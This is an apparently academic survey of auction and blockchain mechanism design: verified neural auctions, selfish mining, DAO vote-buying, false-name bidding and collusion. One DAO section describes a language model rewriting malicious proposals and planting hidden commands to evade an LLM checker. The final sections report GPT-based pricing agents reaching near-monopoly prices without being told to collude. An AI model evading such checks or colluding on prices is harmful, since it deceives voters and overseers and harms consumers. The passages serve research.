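| 3 × 3 | 72 seconds | 0.024 |
| 2 × 3 | 161 seconds | 0.034 |

Extra items slow the solver more than extra bidders do, because it searches over one bidder's bids and each item adds a dimension to the search. Curry and colleagues could not fully explain why two bidders took longer than three.

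In the settings with two items and one or two bidders, gradient search with 1,000 steps found on average 53% to 84% of the certified regret. The search and certified figures come from different random samples, so the percentages are approximate, but the search fell short in every version of the network.

Each certificate covers one bidder in one case, with everyone's true values fixed. Certifying 1,000 random cases removes any doubt about whether the search missed something in those cases, but leaves all other cases unchecked. A few of the sampled cases had regret near 0.1, about ten times the average, and a case outside the sample could be worse.

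### Certifying a whole auction

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, certify strategyproofness for every case at once in single-item auctions, because Myerson's work reduces it to a simpler property, monotonicity. An allocation rule is monotone if a winner who raises their bid still wins when the other bids stay the same. If the rule is monotone and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, bidding honestly is always best, for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

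Without monotonicity, a bidder can gain by misreporting its value. Suppose that, given the other bids, a bidder wins with a bid between 0.4 and 0.6, loses between 0.6 and 0.7, and wins again above 0.7. If its value is 0.65, it loses by bidding 0.65. If it bids 0.5 instead, it wins the item at a price of 0.4 and gains 0.25.

Guo and colleagues study bidders whose values are correlated, as when several firms bid for an oil field of uncertain size. Finding even an approximately optimal auction for three or more such bidders is NP-hard. A natural approach is to calculate each bidder's marginal profit, which is roughly how much selling to that bidder at that bid adds to expected revenue, and give the item to the bidder with the highest marginal profit. For a single bidder whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the marginal profit of a bid b is 2b − 1 if b is above 0.5 and zero if it is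 below.

This greedy rule is usually not monotone when bidders' values are correlated. When one bidder raises a bid, the seller learns about the others' likely values, so a rival's marginal profit can also rise and overtake the first bidder's. The greedy rule's revenue is still a useful upper limit on the revenue of any strategyproof auction of this kind.

The method has four steps:

1. **Imitation.** A network with two layers of 20 ReLU units learns to copy the greedy rule. It is too small to reproduce the rule's fine detail, so it often smooths over the violations of monotonicity.
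2. **Verification.** For each bidder i and each alternative winner j (including "nobody"), a mixed-integer program looks for the largest increase in i's bid that changes the winner from i to j. The other bids can take any values from 0 to 1. With n bidders there are n² programs, and the rule is monotone if none of them finds an increase above zero.
3. **Training on counterexamples.** If a program does find one, it returns the exact bids. Further training penalises the network whenever the bidder's share of the item is smaller at the higher of the two bids.
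4. **Repair.** If violations remain, the auction corrects the price each time it runs. Once the bids are in, the solver finds the highest bid at which the provisional winner would have lost, and this becomes the minimum price.

In the example above, the repair raises the price from 0.4 to 0.7. A bid of 0.5 no longer wins, and the item may go unsold. The repair loses revenue, but it makes the auction strategyproof however badly the training went, which an ordinary cycle of attacks and patches cannot guarantee.

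The solver's answer is slightly less secure than a theorem checked by a proof assistant, because such solvers usually work with rounded numbers. Curry and colleagues found differences of about one millionth between their solver's results and the network's.

### Revenue and running time

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 65 distributions of values. Most were random or hand-made grids, 12 were designed to be difficult, and three came from records of eBay, Ethereum and electricity auctions. The table shows how far average revenue fell below the greedy upper limit. The strongest two-bidder baseline was a RegretNet verified as strategyproof using the same techniques. Another baseline was a second-price auction with the best reserve price, the price below which the seller keeps the item.

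| Distributions | New method | Verified RegretNet | Second-price with reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 with two bidders | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 10 with three bidders | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 with five bidders | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 3 from real auctions | 2.0% | not reported | 22% |

The new method's tenfold advantage over RegretNet with two bidders arises partly because it is given the exact distribution of values, while RegretNet learns from samples. Guo and colleagues also did little to tune RegretNet. The real-world results need similar care because the eBay distribution comes from 13 auctions in which the same two people took part. An error in the distribution would reduce revenue but would not affect strategyproofness, which holds for all bids.

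For nearly all the distributions, the last two steps were unnecessary. With two bidders, the first network was monotone. With more, some attempts failed, and the researchers trained again from a new random start. Two of the deliberately difficult distributions needed the full method. In 100 attempts on one of them, the best network that was monotone without help earned 0.452. The best network overall earned 0.463, close to the limit of 0.468, but it never became monotone in training and so depended on the repair.

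Each of these attempts took between a few minutes and six hours on one processor core. Most of that time went to repairing 10,000 simulated auctions to estimate revenue, but running a single auction is effectively instant. The verified RegretNet used layers of 50 units instead of 20, and checking it for five bidders took 21 to 100 minutes.

### Why the networks must be tiny

Every ReLU unit that can switch state may double the number of combinations the solver has to consider. The monotonicity check includes two copies of the network, one for the lower bid and one for the higher, so 40 units become 80 on/off variables and up to 2^80, or about 10^24, combinations. With layers of 50 units, the maximum is about 10^60. Solvers discard most combinations without examining them, but large enough networks still become impractical to check.

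For one item, a small network loses little revenue, and its inability to copy fine detail even helps. The method also extends to several identical units if each bidder wants only one. Auctions of different items are harder because monotonicity in a single bid no longer establishes whether a bidder can gain by lying. A check of the whole auction would have to vary a bidder's true values as well as the false bid. Utility multiplies those values by the allocation, and the payments in Curry and colleagues' networks took a lot of computation to handle because they also involved a product of two variables.

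The evidence for networks on the scale of five bidders and ten items is therefore still mostly measured regret. Kong and colleagues say that formal verification struggles to scale, and instead look inside a trained auction network. They break its internal activity into features, strengthen or weaken one feature at a time, and observe how revenue and regret change. This can help explain why an auction rewards lying, but the regret they observe still comes from a search.

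### Guarantees that need no check

The repair also works on rules that a language model writes. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) had models write the allocation rule as code and then raised the winner's price until the rule was monotone. Their program can't solve for the price exactly, so it lowers the winner's bid from 1 in steps of 0.00001 until the bidder would lose. It could miss a losing bid between two steps.

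In a simpler test with independent bidders, GPT-3.5-Turbo started from a rule that always returned 0 and reached Myerson's formula after about 200 rounds of trial and error. Newer models, including GPT-4o, produced it within two rounds and cited Myerson. When the researchers deleted the sentence telling GPT-4o that it was an expert in mechanism design, the model searched gradually instead. Its quick success therefore came from recall, which would not help with an unsolved auction.

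Another approach is to use a network that is monotone whatever its weights. In the usual designs, a bidder's priority can only rise with their own bid and only fall with the others' bids, which rules out some good auctions. Guo and colleagues give an example with two equally likely cases. In the first, the first bidder's value is 1 and the second's is 0. In the second, the first bidder's value is 0.5 and the second's is tiny but positive. The second bidder's bid therefore reveals the first bidder's value, and the seller should charge the first bidder 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, for an average of 0.75. In the restricted network, a higher bid from the second bidder can never lower the first bidder's price, so the seller earns at most about 0.5.

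The restriction does less harm when participants arrive one at a time. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, trained a network to accept or reject jobs on shared equipment as they arrive. Each owner reports the job's value, its duration and the resources it needs. The network can never reject a job because its reported value is higher, or accept one because its reported duration or resource needs are greater. Its response to how busy the equipment is is unrestricted. The owner of an accepted job pays the lowest value at which the network would have accepted it, which the program calculates with guaranteed error bounds.

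On a test designed to defeat simpler rules, the network achieved 97.8% of an upper limit on the total value of completed jobs, compared with 93.8% for an earlier strategyproof learner and 89.0% for first come, first served. The network guarantees that owners cannot gain by lying about value, duration or resources. Dehghan and colleagues assume that owners cannot choose when their jobs arrive, so the proof does not cover owners who gain by waiting until demand is lower.

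## Blockchain protocols and token voting, where both methods have been tried

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central operator. In Bitcoin, a miner extends the record by collecting transactions into a block and solving, by trial and error, a puzzle that ties the block to the previous one. The miner earns new bitcoins and transaction fees only if the block ends up in the longest chain. Under the rules, miners must publish each block immediately and build on the longest chain they know, or on the one they heard of first if two are equally long. If everyone follows the rules, a miner with 10% of the computing power earns about 10% of the rewards. The protocol is therefore a mechanism in which participants choose which block to extend and when to publish, and the outcome is who gets paid. Its rules are exact and public, which suits both search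 and proof.

### Selfish mining

The network can't enforce immediate publication, because nobody else knows when a miner found a block. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a pool, meaning a group of miners who act together, can profit by holding blocks back. Their strategy, selfish mining, works as follows:

1. The pool finds a block, keeps it secret and starts work on the next one. Everyone else continues on the public chain.
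2. If the others find a block before the pool finds a second, the pool immediately publishes its own. Two chains of equal length now compete, and the next block decides between them. The pool works on its own chain, along with a fraction γ of the honest miners, who heard of the pool's block first.
3. If the pool finds a second block first, it is two ahead. It keeps mining in secret and publishes one old block for each block the others find.
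4. When its lead shrinks to one, the pool publishes everything. Its chain is the longest, so everyone switches to it, and the blocks that honest miners found in the meantime earn nothing.

The pool also loses blocks when it loses a race. Selfish mining pays if honest miners lose proportionally more, which happens when the pool's share of the computing power, α, satisfies

```
α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)
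```

The threshold is 1/3 if no honest miner hears of the pool's block first (γ = 0), and 1/4 if half of them do (γ = 1/2). It approaches zero for a pool with such good connections that its blocks nearly always arrive first. The pool's share of the blocks in the final chain is

```
[ α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³ ] / [ 1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α) ]
```

| Pool's computing power | Share of blocks at γ = 0 | Share of blocks at γ = 1/2 |
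|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 18% |
| 30% | 27% | 33% |
| 40% | 48% | 53% |

A larger share of the blocks eventually means more money for the pool, because Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles to keep blocks arriving every ten minutes on average. When honest miners' work goes to waste, the puzzles become easier and the pool finds more blocks.

### Computing the best strategy

Eyal and Sirer analysed a single strategy, and a better one might pay for smaller pools. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, looked for the best one by treating the pool's choices as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next situation with known probabilities. The situation consists of the length of the secret branch, the length of the public branch since the two split, and whether the pool can force a tie or has already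 done so. After each new block, the pool chooses one of four actions:

- **Adopt:** give up the secret branch and join the public one.
- **Override:** publish enough blocks to overtake the public branch.
- **Match:** publish enough blocks to create a tie.
- **Wait:** publish nothing and keep mining.

Standard methods for such problems maximise a sum, but the pool wants to maximise its share of the blocks, which is a ratio. Sapirshtein and colleagues therefore start from a guess, ρ, at the best achievable share. In the adjusted problem, the pool gains 1 − ρ for each of its own accepted blocks and loses ρ for each of the others'. With x blocks of its own and y of the others', its total is

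```
(1 − ρ)x − ρy = x − ρ(x + y)
```

This is positive exactly when the pool's share exceeds ρ. The guess was too low if the best strategy's average is positive, and right if it is zero.

Secret branches can grow without limit, so the program caps their length and calculates how much the cap could reduce the pool's earnings. It produces both an exploit, which is a concrete strategy, and a certificate, which is an upper bound on what any other strategy in the model could earn. The strategy improved only slightly on Eyal and Sirer's.

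Eyal and Sirer had proposed a patch in which miners choose at random between chains of equal length. This sets γ to 1/2 and should protect against pools with less than 25% of the power, but the calculation by Sapirshtein and colleagues showed that somewhat smaller pools could still profit. Under the original rule, a miner who already has the honest block ignores a rival chain of equal length that arrives later. Under the random rule, half the miners would switch to it, so the pool can force ties when it previously couldn't.

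All these thresholds assume that published blocks reach everyone instantly. When Sapirshtein and colleagues added delays to the model, there was no longer a threshold, and a miner of any size could gain by occasionally deviating from honest mining.

### SquirRL

Because the best strategy in the simple model is known, researchers can measure how close a search comes to it. In *SquirRL*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to attack simulated blockchains. In the Bitcoin version, the agent observes the lengths of the two branches and the state of any tie, then chooses among the same four actions. Its reward depends on how many of its own blocks and how many of the others' enter the final chain. It learns without being given the probabilities that the exact calculation needs.

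When γ was 1/2 and the agent had more than 25% of the computing power, it came within 1% of the best possible share. With less than 25%, it learned to mine honestly, which is optimal in that case. In a different game, two pools sabotage each other by sending in members who withhold the blocks they find. The trained agents came within 0.01 of the known equilibrium.

The method also works where exact calculation is impractical. On Ethereum, which at the time also used mining but had more complicated rewards, the agent earned more than any published strategy. In another test, Hou and colleagues let the attacker's share of mining power fluctuate as it would have on four real networks in autumn 2019. Starting from a 40% share, the agent earned 58.5% of the blocks on Bitcoin, while the strategy that is optimal when power is constant earned 56.6%.

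The agent's most important discovery was an attack on Casper FFG, a voting system that Ethereum planned to add. Participants put down deposits and vote on which blocks become permanent, and those who vote for the losing side forfeit part of their deposit. Earlier researchers had proved that honest voting is an equilibrium for anyone with less than a third of the votes. The agent could mine as well as vote, and it learned to time the release of secret blocks so that honest voters ended up on the losing side. This raised its share of the voting rewards by up to 30%. The earlier proof was correct, but it covered only voting, and the attack also required mining. Hou and colleagues used a simplified version of Casper, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the full system.

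### More than one attacker

The exact calculation assumes one strategic miner facing honest ones. With two or more, each has to guess what the others are hiding, and the problem is no longer a Markov decision process. In Hou and colleagues' first simulation of this setting, a strategic miner could earn less than an honest one even by copying it, which should be impossible. This happened because the simulation forced strategic miners to act after the honest miner. The corrected version gave every miner several turns between blocks.

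When one of two strategic miners used the best single-attacker strategy, the other, a trained agent, earned more than it would have by using the same strategy. So the best response to honest miners is not an equilibrium between two attackers. With three trained agents, none earned more than it would have by mining honestly. Agents that forced more ties soon lost reward and went back to honest mining. Hou and colleagues had even given the agents a bonus for withholding blocks during part of the training, so that they would explore that strategy. They say the result suggests, but does not prove, that honest mining is an equilibrium with three or more strategic miners.

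They also noted that nobody had observed selfish mining on a real network. That changed in August 2025, when the blockchain project Qubic directed its miners at the cryptocurrency Monero and announced a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, reconstructed the campaign from about 59,000 blocks. Qubic's share of the blocks averaged 23% and never reached a majority for as long as a day.

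During ten periods of apparent selfish mining, Qubic had about 28% of the computing power. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so γ was close to zero and the threshold for profitable selfish mining was about 33%. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that such a pool would receive 24.6% of the blocks, and Qubic received 25.8%. Its attacks slowed the chain, which made later puzzles easier and earned it about 460 extra blocks in the gaps between attacks. But Qubic collected only 11,045 blocks over the attacks and gaps combined, 4% fewer than Lee and Kim estimate it would have earned by mining honestly.

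The theory correctly predicted the loss, but it would also have predicted that a profit-seeking miner wouldn't try. The model counts only mining rewards, and Qubic also had its own token to promote. Lee and Kim suggest that publicity may have been part of the payoff, although Qubic's token fell by 43% over the period they studied.

### Later searches for lower thresholds

*Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) collects the thresholds that later work found. It lists an exact figure of 23.2% for Bitcoin, from Sapirshtein and colleagues, and several lower ones from reinforcement learning under different assumptions.

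| What the model adds | Smallest share of power that profits |
|---|---|
| Occasional very large fees, after three halvings of the block reward | 20% |
| The same, after five halvings | 12% |
| Half the other miners accept small bribes | 21% |
| Three-quarters of the other miners accept small bribes | 19% |

Large fees matter because a miner who withholds blocks can compete for a single valuable block, and they matter more as Bitcoin's fixed reward halves every few years. These thresholds come from search, so they are upper limits, and a better agent might profit with less mining power. Open problems listed in the survey by Li and colleagues include several competing attackers, realistic network delays and protocols that don't use the longest chain.

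### CheckMate

Rain, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security*, instead try to prove that a protocol has no profitable deviation. The user writes the protocol as a game tree. At each branching point, one participant chooses an action, and each end point lists what every participant receives. The payoffs can contain unknowns, such as a fee f. The user also marks the honest path, the sequence of actions that the designer intends.

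A payment channel is a simple example. Two people pay money into a joint deposit, trade privately, and record only the final balances on the blockchain. Suppose A and B each own 5 of a deposit of 10, but an older record shows A with 8. A can close the channel honestly or submit the older record. If A cheats, B can ignore it or pay a fee f to object and take the whole deposit.

| Path | A receives | B receives |
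|---|---|---|
| A closes honestly | 5 | 5 |
| A cheats, B ignores it | 8 | 2 |
| A cheats, B objects | 0 | 10 − f |

CheckMate tests three main properties:

- **Weak immunity:** a participant who follows the rules never suffers a loss, whatever the others do. Here this requires f to be at most 5, since otherwise B ends up with less than 5 after objecting.
- **Practicality:** at every point, following the rules is in each participant's interest, provided everyone acts in their own interest from then on. This holds whenever f is below 8. B would rather have 10 − f than 2, and A, who expects the objection, closes honestly.
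- **Collusion resilience:** no group can gain by deviating together while everyone else follows the rules. A and B can't gain as a pair because no path pays out more than the deposit.

With a fee of 6, A has no reason to cheat, but B would lose 1 if A cheated anyway. A protocol can therefore be practical without being weakly immune.

To check a property, CheckMate creates a true-or-false variable for each action. It requires that exactly one action is chosen at each branching point, that the choices follow the honest path, and that the property holds for all permitted values of the unknowns. A solver called Z3 then searches for a set of choices that meets these requirements. If no single set works for all values, CheckMate splits the problem into cases, such as f ≤ 5 and f > 5, and tries each one.

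If every case succeeds, the property holds, and the user can ask for the strategies that prove it. If a case fails, CheckMate can return a counterexample that lists the harmful actions and who gains or loses from them. It can also calculate the weakest extra condition on the payoffs that would make the property hold, which in the example is f ≤ 5. If no payoff values would make it hold, the designer has to change the protocol's structure.

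Rain and colleagues ran CheckMate on 15 benchmarks. Five model blockchain protocols, and the rest are an auction, two versions of tic-tac-toe and seven textbook games. The table lists some of the benchmarks and how long CheckMate took to check all properties for each.

| Benchmark | Players | Points in the tree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 4 | 92 | 0.1 seconds |
| Closing a payment channel | 2 | 221 | 0.3 seconds |
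| Routing a payment | 3 | 21,688 | 7 seconds |
| Unlocking a routed payment | 5 | 36,113 | 11 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe without symmetric positions | 2 | 58,748 | 108 seconds |
| Full tic-tac-toe | 2 | 549,946 | no answer within an hour |

The unlocking protocol, in which intermediaries pass a payment along a chain of channels, failed the test for collusion. The counterexample was a known attack in which some intermediaries cooperate to bypass others and take their fees. No restriction on the payoffs prevents it. The auction also failed, because the auctioneer can collude with a bidder to make sure that bidder gets the item.

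### Comparing SquirRL and CheckMate

| | SquirRL | CheckMate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A simulator and a list of actions | A complete game tree with payoffs |
| Length of the game | Thousands of blocks | A fixed, small number of moves |
| Numbers such as fees and shares of power | Fixed or randomly varying in each experiment | Can remain unknown |
| Groups that cooperate | Only if the user models the group as one agent | Checks every group |
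| If it finds an exploit | A strategy with an estimated profit | A counterexample that holds exactly in the model |
| If it finds none | Weak evidence of safety | A proof for the model |

Rain and colleagues' method can't replace a simulator for studying selfish mining, because the tree of possible choices gets too large. With four choices at each step, the tree has over a million end points after ten steps, and a mining attack can go on for much longer. SquirRL avoids this problem by learning a strategy that covers many situations at once, but it can't rule out a better one.

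Both depend on someone listing the possible actions. In the payment-channel example, the tree has no branch in which A bribes miners to keep B's objection out of the blockchain until the deadline passes. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks of this kind, which cross from one part of the system to another. It defines a protocol as secure only if participants can't expect to earn more when the protocol runs alongside the miners, the communication network and other protocols than when it runs alone.

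They then prove how long a deadline must be to withstand such bribes. Suppose miners with 2% of Bitcoin's computing power always take the best fee available now and ignore bribes that would pay out later. With a deadline of 144 blocks, or about a day, there is only about a 5% chance that none of these miners produces a block in time. Avarikioti and colleagues calculate that this deadline is safe if the bribe is below 36 times the fee on the transaction under attack. Their model lets miners leave out transactions but not withhold blocks, so it excludes selfish mining.

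### Buying votes in a decentralised organisation

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) manages a blockchain project's rules and funds through votes, usually weighted by how many of the project's tokens each member holds. Anyone can buy these tokens. In many DAOs, a program carries out any proposal that passes. Most votes are a choice between yes and no, so the theorem that ranked voting can be manipulated doesn't apply. The loopholes concern who can vote, when they can vote and what they know.

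*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the code and documentation of 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, along with 28 past attacks. The researchers judged that different governance rules would have prevented 16 of the attacks. Six of the 16 relied on software bugs. In the other ten, the attackers acquired enough tokens to win a vote, which works even if the code has no bugs. Five of these ten failed, each time because a trusted party could block the result.

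A vote at the lending project Compound in July 2024 combined three weaknesses:

- **Votes for sale.** Tokens carried voting power as soon as someone bought them. Over four months, a group assembled more than 680,000 across 29 addresses. Like false names in an auction, the separate addresses hid its size, and other members suspected that it held about 325,000.
- **Late voting.** The group's first two proposals failed, and fewer members bothered to vote against the third. In the last 34 minutes or so, 82% of the votes in favour arrived, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes out of the 682,191 in favour.
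- **No veto.** Members objected strongly in the project's forum, but nobody had the power to cancel the proposal.

The group followed the voting rules throughout. Compound later gave a trusted party a veto.

Pahari and colleagues found all three weaknesses in seven of the 48 DAOs. Only four had a rule against last-minute voting, such as extending the vote if turnout reaches the minimum near the deadline or accepting only "no" votes on the last day. Fifteen had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. The sample dates from May 2024, so some DAOs may have changed their rules since.

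Each safeguard has a drawback. A veto protects the treasury, but it also lets a few people overrule the majority, which is what a DAO is meant to avoid. It works only if the veto holder watches for attacks, and one of the successful attacks took place in a DAO whose veto holder did nothing. Pahari and colleagues reached their findings by reading rules and past cases, without a search program or formal proof. A tool like CheckMate could in principle check such a voting rule, but only if its user included buying tokens and voting late among the possible actions.

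### Proposals that don't do what they describe

A DAO proposal has two parts, a description for voters and code that runs if the proposal passes. The rules don't require the two to match, and few voters can read the code. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares the description with the code before the code runs.

The system copies the state of the blockchain just after someone submits the proposal, simulates a successful vote on the copy and records what the code does. A language model, GPT-4o in the main version, then has to find a passage in the description that justifies each action. For risky actions, such as moving money or transferring control, the passage must name an address, an amount or a specific operation, rather than vaguely mention updating responsibilities.

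On 144 hand-labelled proposals, GPT-4o caught 47% of the mismatches when asked directly whether the code did anything malicious or hidden. It caught 83% when it had to check the actions one at a time and find a justification for each, and 100% when it also applied the stricter standard for risky actions. On a larger set of 3,864 proposals, the full system caught 98%, and about 18% of its warnings were false alarms.

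Cai and colleagues then applied the system to 10,190 proposals that DAOs had already carried out. The simulation worked for 89% of them. The system flagged 671, and manual review confirmed 544 mismatches. The reviewers classed 475 of these as careless, for example because an administrator had written almost nothing. The other 69 showed clear malicious intent. In one case, the description was the single letter "a" and the code moved a large sum. In another, the description named the project's marketing wallet as the recipient, but the tokens went to an unrelated address.

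The paper's summary describes all 69 as previously unreported, but a later passage uses that term only for the nine that project teams confirmed. The accuracy figures may not apply to this scan, because human experts found mismatches in 23% of the 3,864 labelled proposals, while the system flagged 7% of the proposals it scanned.

A proposer who knows about the check can write a description to get past it. Cai and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o rewrite malicious descriptions over several rounds. About 20% of the attempts succeeded when the attacker knew only the published method, and about 30% when it had the check's exact instructions. An attempt counted as successful if it passed the check and would also have misled a simulated voter. Automatically adding new rules after each round helped little. Hiding commands to the language model in the description worked more often, but the success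 rate fell to 4% when the researchers marked the description as untrusted text.

The two DAO studies disagree about which weakness matters most. Both use the same earlier survey of attacks, but Cai and colleagues find that misleading descriptions were central to 26 of the 33 attacks, with losses of about $201 million, while Pahari and colleagues emphasise token purchases. The categories can overlap, since someone who buys votes can also write a misleading description, but the remedies differ. Compound's members understood the proposal well enough to oppose it, so comparing its description with its code would not have protected them.

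## Exploits that a proof of strategyproofness does not rule out

The definition of strategyproofness changes one participant's report and holds everything else fixed. It therefore assumes that each participant acts alone under one identity, that no one makes payments outside the mechanism, that the mechanism runs only once, and that the seller follows the rules. When one of these assumptions fails, people may be able to exploit the mechanism even if the proof is correct and the software matches the formal statement.

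### One bidder, two names

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, introduced earlier, can also auction several different items at once, with bids on single items or on bundles. It accepts the compatible set of bids with the highest total, and each winner pays for the others' loss:

```
(highest total the others could reach without this winner)
    − (total of the others' accepted bids)
```

With a single item for sale, the first term is the second-highest bid and the second term is zero, so this is the second-price auction.

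Suppose items A and B are for sale. The first bidder offers 10 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. A rival values the pair at 6. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and pays 6. But the rival can register as two people, X and Y, and bid 10 for A as X and 10 for B as Y. These bids total 20, so both X and Y win.

```
X pays 10 − 10 = 0
Y pays 10 − 10 = 0
```

Without X, the others could reach a total of 10, from either the first bidder's offer or Y's bid. With X, they still get 10 from Y's bid, so X does not appear to reduce their total and pays nothing. The same is true of Y. The rival therefore gets a pair worth 6 for free, the seller's revenue falls from 6 to 0, and the items go to the bidder who values them less.

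The trick is profitable only if each false bid is above 7. Two false bids of b each, with b between 5 and 10, win both items at a total price of 20 − 2b, so two bids of 6 would cost the rival 8.

This exploit also depends on the first bidder wanting the items only as a pair. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2006) proves that a bidder never gains from using false names in a VCG auction if the other bidders' combined valuation is submodular, meaning that an extra item adds less value the more items they already have. The earlier two-unit example meets this condition. The winner of both units pays 8 in total under one name but would pay 8 for each unit under two, because the rival would win a unit if either name were absent.

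A mechanism is false-name-proof if no participant can gain by using several identities. A simple example is a second-price auction that sells all the items as one bundle, where an extra name can only raise the price. This can waste a lot of value. If ten bidders each want a different one of ten items and value it at 10, giving each bidder the item they want is worth 100 in total, but the bundle is worth only 10 to whoever wins it.

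Some auctions are false-name-proof, meaning that bidders can't gain by bidding under several identities. But Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in 2004 that no such auction of several items always gives them to the bidders who value them most. In 2010, Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, no false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the achievable value, which is about 18% for ten items.

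*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a stronger attack, in which a bidder sees the result and then abandons some of their false names. Suppose the first bidder again offers 10 for the pair, a second bidder offers 4 for B, and a third values A at 3. Without withdrawal, false names can't help the third bidder, because winning A alone costs at least 6 and any name that wins B must pay at least 4, both more than A is worth to them. But if they bid 10 for A under the name X and 10 for B under the name Y, X owes nothing and Y owes 4. They can then abandon Y and keep A for free.

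### Bidders who agree beforehand

A second-price auction is strategyproof, but bidders can still gain by colluding. Suppose three bidders value the item at 10, 9 and 4. If they all bid their true values, the first wins at a price of 9 and gains 1. If the second agrees to bid 0, the price drops to 4 and the first gains 6. The first can then pay half of the extra 5 to the second, and the seller receives 5 less.

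The partner has no reason to break this agreement. The first bidder still bids 10, so the partner could win only by paying 10 for an item worth 9. The second-price rule, which makes honesty safe for a lone bidder, also makes this kind of collusion more stable than it would be in a first-price auction. There, the first bidder would have to bid just above 4 to benefit from a similar deal, and the partner could then win with a bid of 5 and gain 4.

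Group strategyproofness extends the guarantee to coalitions. In its strong form, no group can change its reports so that at least one member gains and none loses. The second-price auction fails this test because the second-highest bidder can bid 0 and lose nothing, while the winner pays less. A weaker form rules out only changes that benefit every member. The second-price auction satisfies this form because only one bidder can win, but both bidders can gain if the winner pays the other on the side.

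Deferred acceptance also fails the strong test. In the earlier school example, if Cal ranks school Z first, Ana and Ben both get their first choices and Cal still ends up at Z. Top trading cycles is group strategyproof and reaches this result from honest lists, but it does so by ignoring Cal's priority at school X.

Mechanisms that also resist coalitions whose members can pay each other are much more limited. Goldberg and Hartline showed in 2005 that when each participant's private information is a single number, such a mechanism essentially has to offer each participant a price fixed in advance. A seller with one item would have to choose the buyer before seeing any bids. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the item would be worth 1/2 to its recipient on average, compared with 2/3 in a second-price auction.

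### High prices without an agreement

Participants who meet repeatedly can collude without an agreement. If a firm expects that cutting its price today will start a price war tomorrow, it may keep its price high. Economists call this tacit collusion, and competition law may not cover it because the law targets agreements. Ordinary price competition is not strategyproof, but repetition also undermines guarantees about single auctions, because bidders can reward or punish each other in later ones.

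Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would reach collusive prices without being told to. Two firms each let a copy of GPT-4 set their price for 300 periods. Each copy saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. Each copy was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

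The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. One repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Under both prompts, prices exceeded the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price. Under the first prompt, prices were sometimes above the monopoly level, and total profit was close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn.

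In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The table shows average results over the last 50 periods, in units where each product costs 1 to supply.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt mentioning lower prices | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt stressing profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

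Fish and colleagues tested why prices stayed high by resetting saved runs and replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more in repeated first-price auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders valued the item equally, so competition in a one-off auction would leave them no profit. When the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean higher profits, each bidder earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, which resembles collusion. With a reminder that higher bids win more often instead, each earned 0.6%.

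This sensitivity doesn't make the risk negligible, since firms are likely to adjust their prompts until profits rise. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) automated that process. The optimised prompts made tacit collusion steadier and also worked in markets the agents had not seen. They included advice such as keeping a stable discount relative to the competitor and avoiding equal prices.

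### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

Prices can also be high because an agent misunderstands its market. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that collusion requires enforcement, meaning that a firm must expect its rivals to make a price cut unprofitable. To test this, they copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compared its rival's later behaviour in the copy and the original. A rival concerned only with current profit would match about 30–45% of a cut, so enforcement requires a stronger response.

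The test distinguished two groups of agents whose prices and profits looked identical. Tran and Yu trained both groups from the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, one against a rival that copied the agent's last price and the other against a rival that often undercut it. When paired with copies of themselves, agents in both groups charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

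The first group had only learned not to cut prices. Its agents ignored a rival's cut, so cutting was profitable. In the second group, agents matched the cut in full and kept prices low for several periods, so a 10% cut lost money. This response appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

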